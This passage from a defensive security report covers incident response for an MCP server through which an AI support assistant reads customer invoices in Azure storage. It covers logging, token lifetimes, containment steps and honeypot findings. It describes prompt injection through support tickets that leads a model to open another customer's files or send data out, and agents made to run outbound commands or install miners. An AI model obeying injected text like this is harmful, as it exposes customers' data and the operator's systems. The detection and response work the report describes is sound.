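| What to record | Where | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The text the model read, and where each passage came from | Host | Whether a ticket suggested the file |
| The tool and its exact parameters | MCP server or gateway | What the model requested |
| The caller | MCP server, from the verified token | Which employee or program made the call |
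| The cloud identity and the file it opened | Azure Storage | What Azure allowed, and for whom |
| The destination of each outgoing connection | Outbound filter | Whether the server contacted an unexpected host |

The host should attach the same reference number to a ticket and to every tool call the model makes while handling it. Otherwise, the investigator has to match records by time, which is unreliable when three teams use the server at once.

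A complete log would also be a second copy of the customers' data. The company can avoid this by storing a hash of each invoice instead of its text. An investigator can still check whether a leaked file is the one the server returned, but can't recover the contents if someone has since deleted the file. The company should store the logs outside the server, because an intruder who took over the server could alter them. The NSA suggests sending logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring system.

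Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists what Azure can log about each file access: the file's path, the requester's ID and network address, the role assignment that allowed the request and a hash of the access token. A company using Azure has to turn on this logging before an incident. If the MCP server also logs a hash of each token it uses, an investigator can match entries in the two logs without either log containing a usable token.

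Azure's managed identity sign-in log can't replace these records. It shows when a program obtained a token, and Microsoft groups similar sign-ins into one row. A program may use one token for thousands of file reads, none of which appear in the log.

### The same query under different identities

Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) shows how a database's log depends on the identity used when agents query it through an MCP server. If two employees ask an assistant for the same customer's record under a managed identity, the log contains two entries with the same operator and query, which differ only in time. Under the on-behalf-of flow, each entry names the employee. Azure SQL's audit log also has a field for the application that connected on the user's behalf, so an investigator can distinguish a query made through the MCP server from one the employee ran directly.

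Microsoft writes that the database can then show "who did this." But if a ticket misled the model, the log would list the employee who opened the ticket. Without the host's record of what the model read, the company could blame the wrong person.

A company that uses a managed identity can still identify the caller by matching the server's log with the database's, as long as the server's log is complete. If the log has to show which of several copies of a server acted, Microsoft recommends giving each copy a system-assigned managed identity, which belongs to a single resource.

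### Telling a steered model from a stolen token

A steered model, a thief with a stolen token and an intruder who runs code on the server leave different traces:

| Evidence | Steered model | Stolen token | Intruder on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tool call in the server's log | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Network address in Azure's log | The server's | Usually a different one | The server's |
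| Token hash in Azure's log | One the server logged | One the server logged | Possibly one the server never logged |
| Text in the model's context that suggests the file | Usually | No | No |

A steered model is the hardest to detect because each request looks normal on its own. The investigator has to check whether each call made sense for the ticket. Warning signs include a file that belongs to a different customer, a tool the task didn't require, or an unusual number of files. If the assistant normally opens three files per ticket, an automatic alert on file counts would easily catch a ticket where it opened thirty, but would miss one where it opened a single wrong invoice.

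Refused requests can also indicate misuse, and the NSA recommends monitoring for authorisation failures. Separate identities make misuse easier to spot. If a misled model names the payroll account in a request, the log shows a refusal instead of what looks like the payroll team's normal work.

The best clue that a token has been stolen is the network address it is used from. Palo Alto Networks' *Remote usage of an Azure Managed Identity token* describes an alert for when someone uses a token outside the cloud environment. Such an alert might miss a thief working from a rented machine in Azure, so the company running the server should also compare each request's source address with the server's outgoing address. This is much easier if the server has a fixed address.

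An intruder on the server uses the expected address, so the company also needs to monitor the server's programs. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* recommends checking which programs start others. An AI server that suddenly starts a command shell is suspicious, no matter how the intruder got in.

### How long a stolen token keeps working

Mathur (2024), a Microsoft employee, explains in *Token expiry best practice in always on azure function* that one of the company's software libraries keeps a token until less than five minutes remain before it expires, which by default means 23 hours and 55 minutes. This is consistent with Azure's 24-hour cache for managed identity tokens.

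Nobody can revoke such a token early. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation feature can cancel some programs' tokens almost immediately, but Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* states that it doesn't support managed identities. The feature also works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, which is a different service from Azure Storage. Microsoft says Conditional Access, which can restrict sign-ins by location or risk, doesn't cover managed identities either.

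When a thief has a managed identity's token, removing the identity's roles can end the thief's access much sooner than deleting the identity. Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions* explains that existing tokens remain valid after the deletion and that Azure's role system keeps accepting them until they expire. Deleting an identity also leaves its role assignments in place. If an administrator removes the roles, the thief can still use the token to authenticate to Azure as that identity, but the identity no longer has permission to open any files.

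Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* gives the delays for removing roles. Together with the token's lifetime, they determine how long the thief may keep access:

| What the administrator does | How long the stolen token may still open files |
|---|---|
| Removes roles assigned directly to the identity on the storage accounts | Up to 10 minutes |
| Removes the identity from a group that holds the roles | Several hours, at most until the token expires |
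| Removes a built-in file-access role assigned to a whole management group | Possibly several hours |
| Deletes the identity but leaves its roles | Until the token expires, up to about 24 hours |

Changes to group membership take longer to apply because the token lists the identity's groups, and that list stays the same until Azure issues a new token. Microsoft therefore recommends assigning roles directly to a managed identity when changes need to take effect quickly.

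For roles assigned directly, the total exposure is:

time until someone notices + time to remove the roles + up to 10 minutes

Suppose Azure issues a token at 9:00 and a thief copies it immediately. The company notices at 13:00, and an administrator removes the identity's roles by 13:05. The thief should lose access by 13:15, after 4 hours and 15 minutes. If the administrator only deleted the identity, the token could work until about 9:00 the next day, 20 hours after the company noticed the theft. When the administrator removes the roles, almost all the exposure comes from the four hours before anyone noticed, so detecting the theft sooner would help more than removing the roles faster.

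### The order of response

WWT, a technology consultancy, recommends containing an incident before investigating it. Its example relies on continuous access evaluation to cancel the stolen token, so a company that uses managed identities has to remove the roles instead. The invented company could respond in this order:

1. **Stop outbound traffic.** The company blocks the server's outgoing connections, so that the server can't leak another token, and pauses the assistant's replies, since a misled model can send data out that way.
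2. **Withdraw the identity's rights.** An administrator removes the identity's roles on all 6 accounts. Under the shared identity, this interrupts all three teams' work, whereas separate identities would confine the interruption to one team. If the logs clearly point to a steered model, pausing the assistant may be enough. If they don't, a short interruption is better than leaving a thief with access while the company investigates.
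3. **Preserve evidence and patch.** The company saves the logs and a copy of the running server before restarting it. In one attack that Wiz recorded, the malicious program kept running in memory after its installation files were gone, so a restart would have destroyed much of the evidence. The company then installs the fix on every copy of the server. The NSA's recommended inventory of servers and versions makes those copies easier to find. If an intruder ran code on the server, the company should rebuild it from a clean copy, because a patch doesn't remove the intruder.
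4. **Review what the attacker reached.** An investigator lists every file the identity opened since the earliest possible time of the theft, then separates the server's normal requests from the suspicious ones by address, token hash and matching tool call. If the storage logs are missing, the company has to assume that the attacker read everything within the identity's blast radius.

After an injection, the company has to apply a patch and restrict the tool or parameter the attacker used, for example with the rule that limits the assistant to the ticket author's folder. It also has to remove the attacker's text from saved tickets and attachments, or the assistant may read the same instructions again.

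The old identity should not get its roles back on the same day, because the stolen token may still be valid and the thief could use it to open files again. It is safer to give the repaired server a new managed identity, or to wait until every token the thief could have copied has expired.

If the review shows that the attacker opened a file containing a password, the company has to change that password. It should also revoke the user delegation keys for the affected accounts.

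### What attackers have done so far

Much of the evidence about real attacks comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers put online to record what attackers do. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) describes an early experiment by the security company GreyNoise with three kinds of decoy. One was open to anyone, one required a key, and one imitated a developer's server with a deliberately exposed key. GreyNoise saw no exploitation attempts specific to MCP.

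Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine. The campaign targeted both language models and MCP servers, so the total doesn't show how many sessions involved MCP.

In August 2026, Wiz, a cloud security company, published results from 90 days of honeypot data. Its decoys included several tools for building agents and LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to language models and MCP servers. Wiz doesn't report how many attacks it recorded, so its findings show what attackers tried but not how often.

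Wiz saw attackers exploit two MCP-related flaws in LiteLLM without needing a model to read or follow any text. One flaw let callers in without a valid login. The other let them run commands through a function for testing MCP server settings, and attackers used it to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Attackers also extracted LiteLLM's master key from the program's memory, so keeping a key out of files isn't enough to protect it from an intruder on the server.

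Wiz reports prompt injection against agents built with LangChain, Flowise and similar tools. The attackers tried to make the agents run a command that contacted an outside address, which would confirm that the attack had worked. Some successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz inferred the prompts from the programs that ran and from published techniques, which is weaker evidence than a recorded prompt. Wiz also describes the instructions as part of requests to the agents, whereas an attack on the support assistant would arrive in a ticket that an employee asked the model to read.

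Attackers target real AI systems as well as decoys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigations of activity against a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI systems, including the theft of credentials. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 294 of the 3,074 gateways in a Wiz scan, or 9.6%, accepted a publicly known administrator key. The scan counted gateways that attackers could enter, whether or not any had done so. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes Wiz's own demonstration that an intruder could go on to steal cloud credentials from such a gateway.

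Outside demonstrations, there is very little public evidence of injected text leading a model to misuse a victim's cloud rights. Wiz recorded credential theft and apparent prompt injection, but no case in which the injection led to misuse of cloud rights. Sekoia, another security company, reports a closer case, in which an attacker stole credentials from a Flowise server and tried to misuse the server's AI agent, but the server was a decoy set up by Sekoia. The NSA lists what it calls real-world MCP security issues, but its clearest examples of attackers steering a model, such as those involving WhatsApp and GitHub, are researchers' demonstrations.

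Honeypots are also poorly suited to finding this kind of attack. They attract people who scan the internet for exposed servers, but the invented company's assistant is private and receives malicious text through its ticket system. A real victim might not recognise the attack either. If the company logged only storage requests, a successful injection would look like the assistant opening another invoice.
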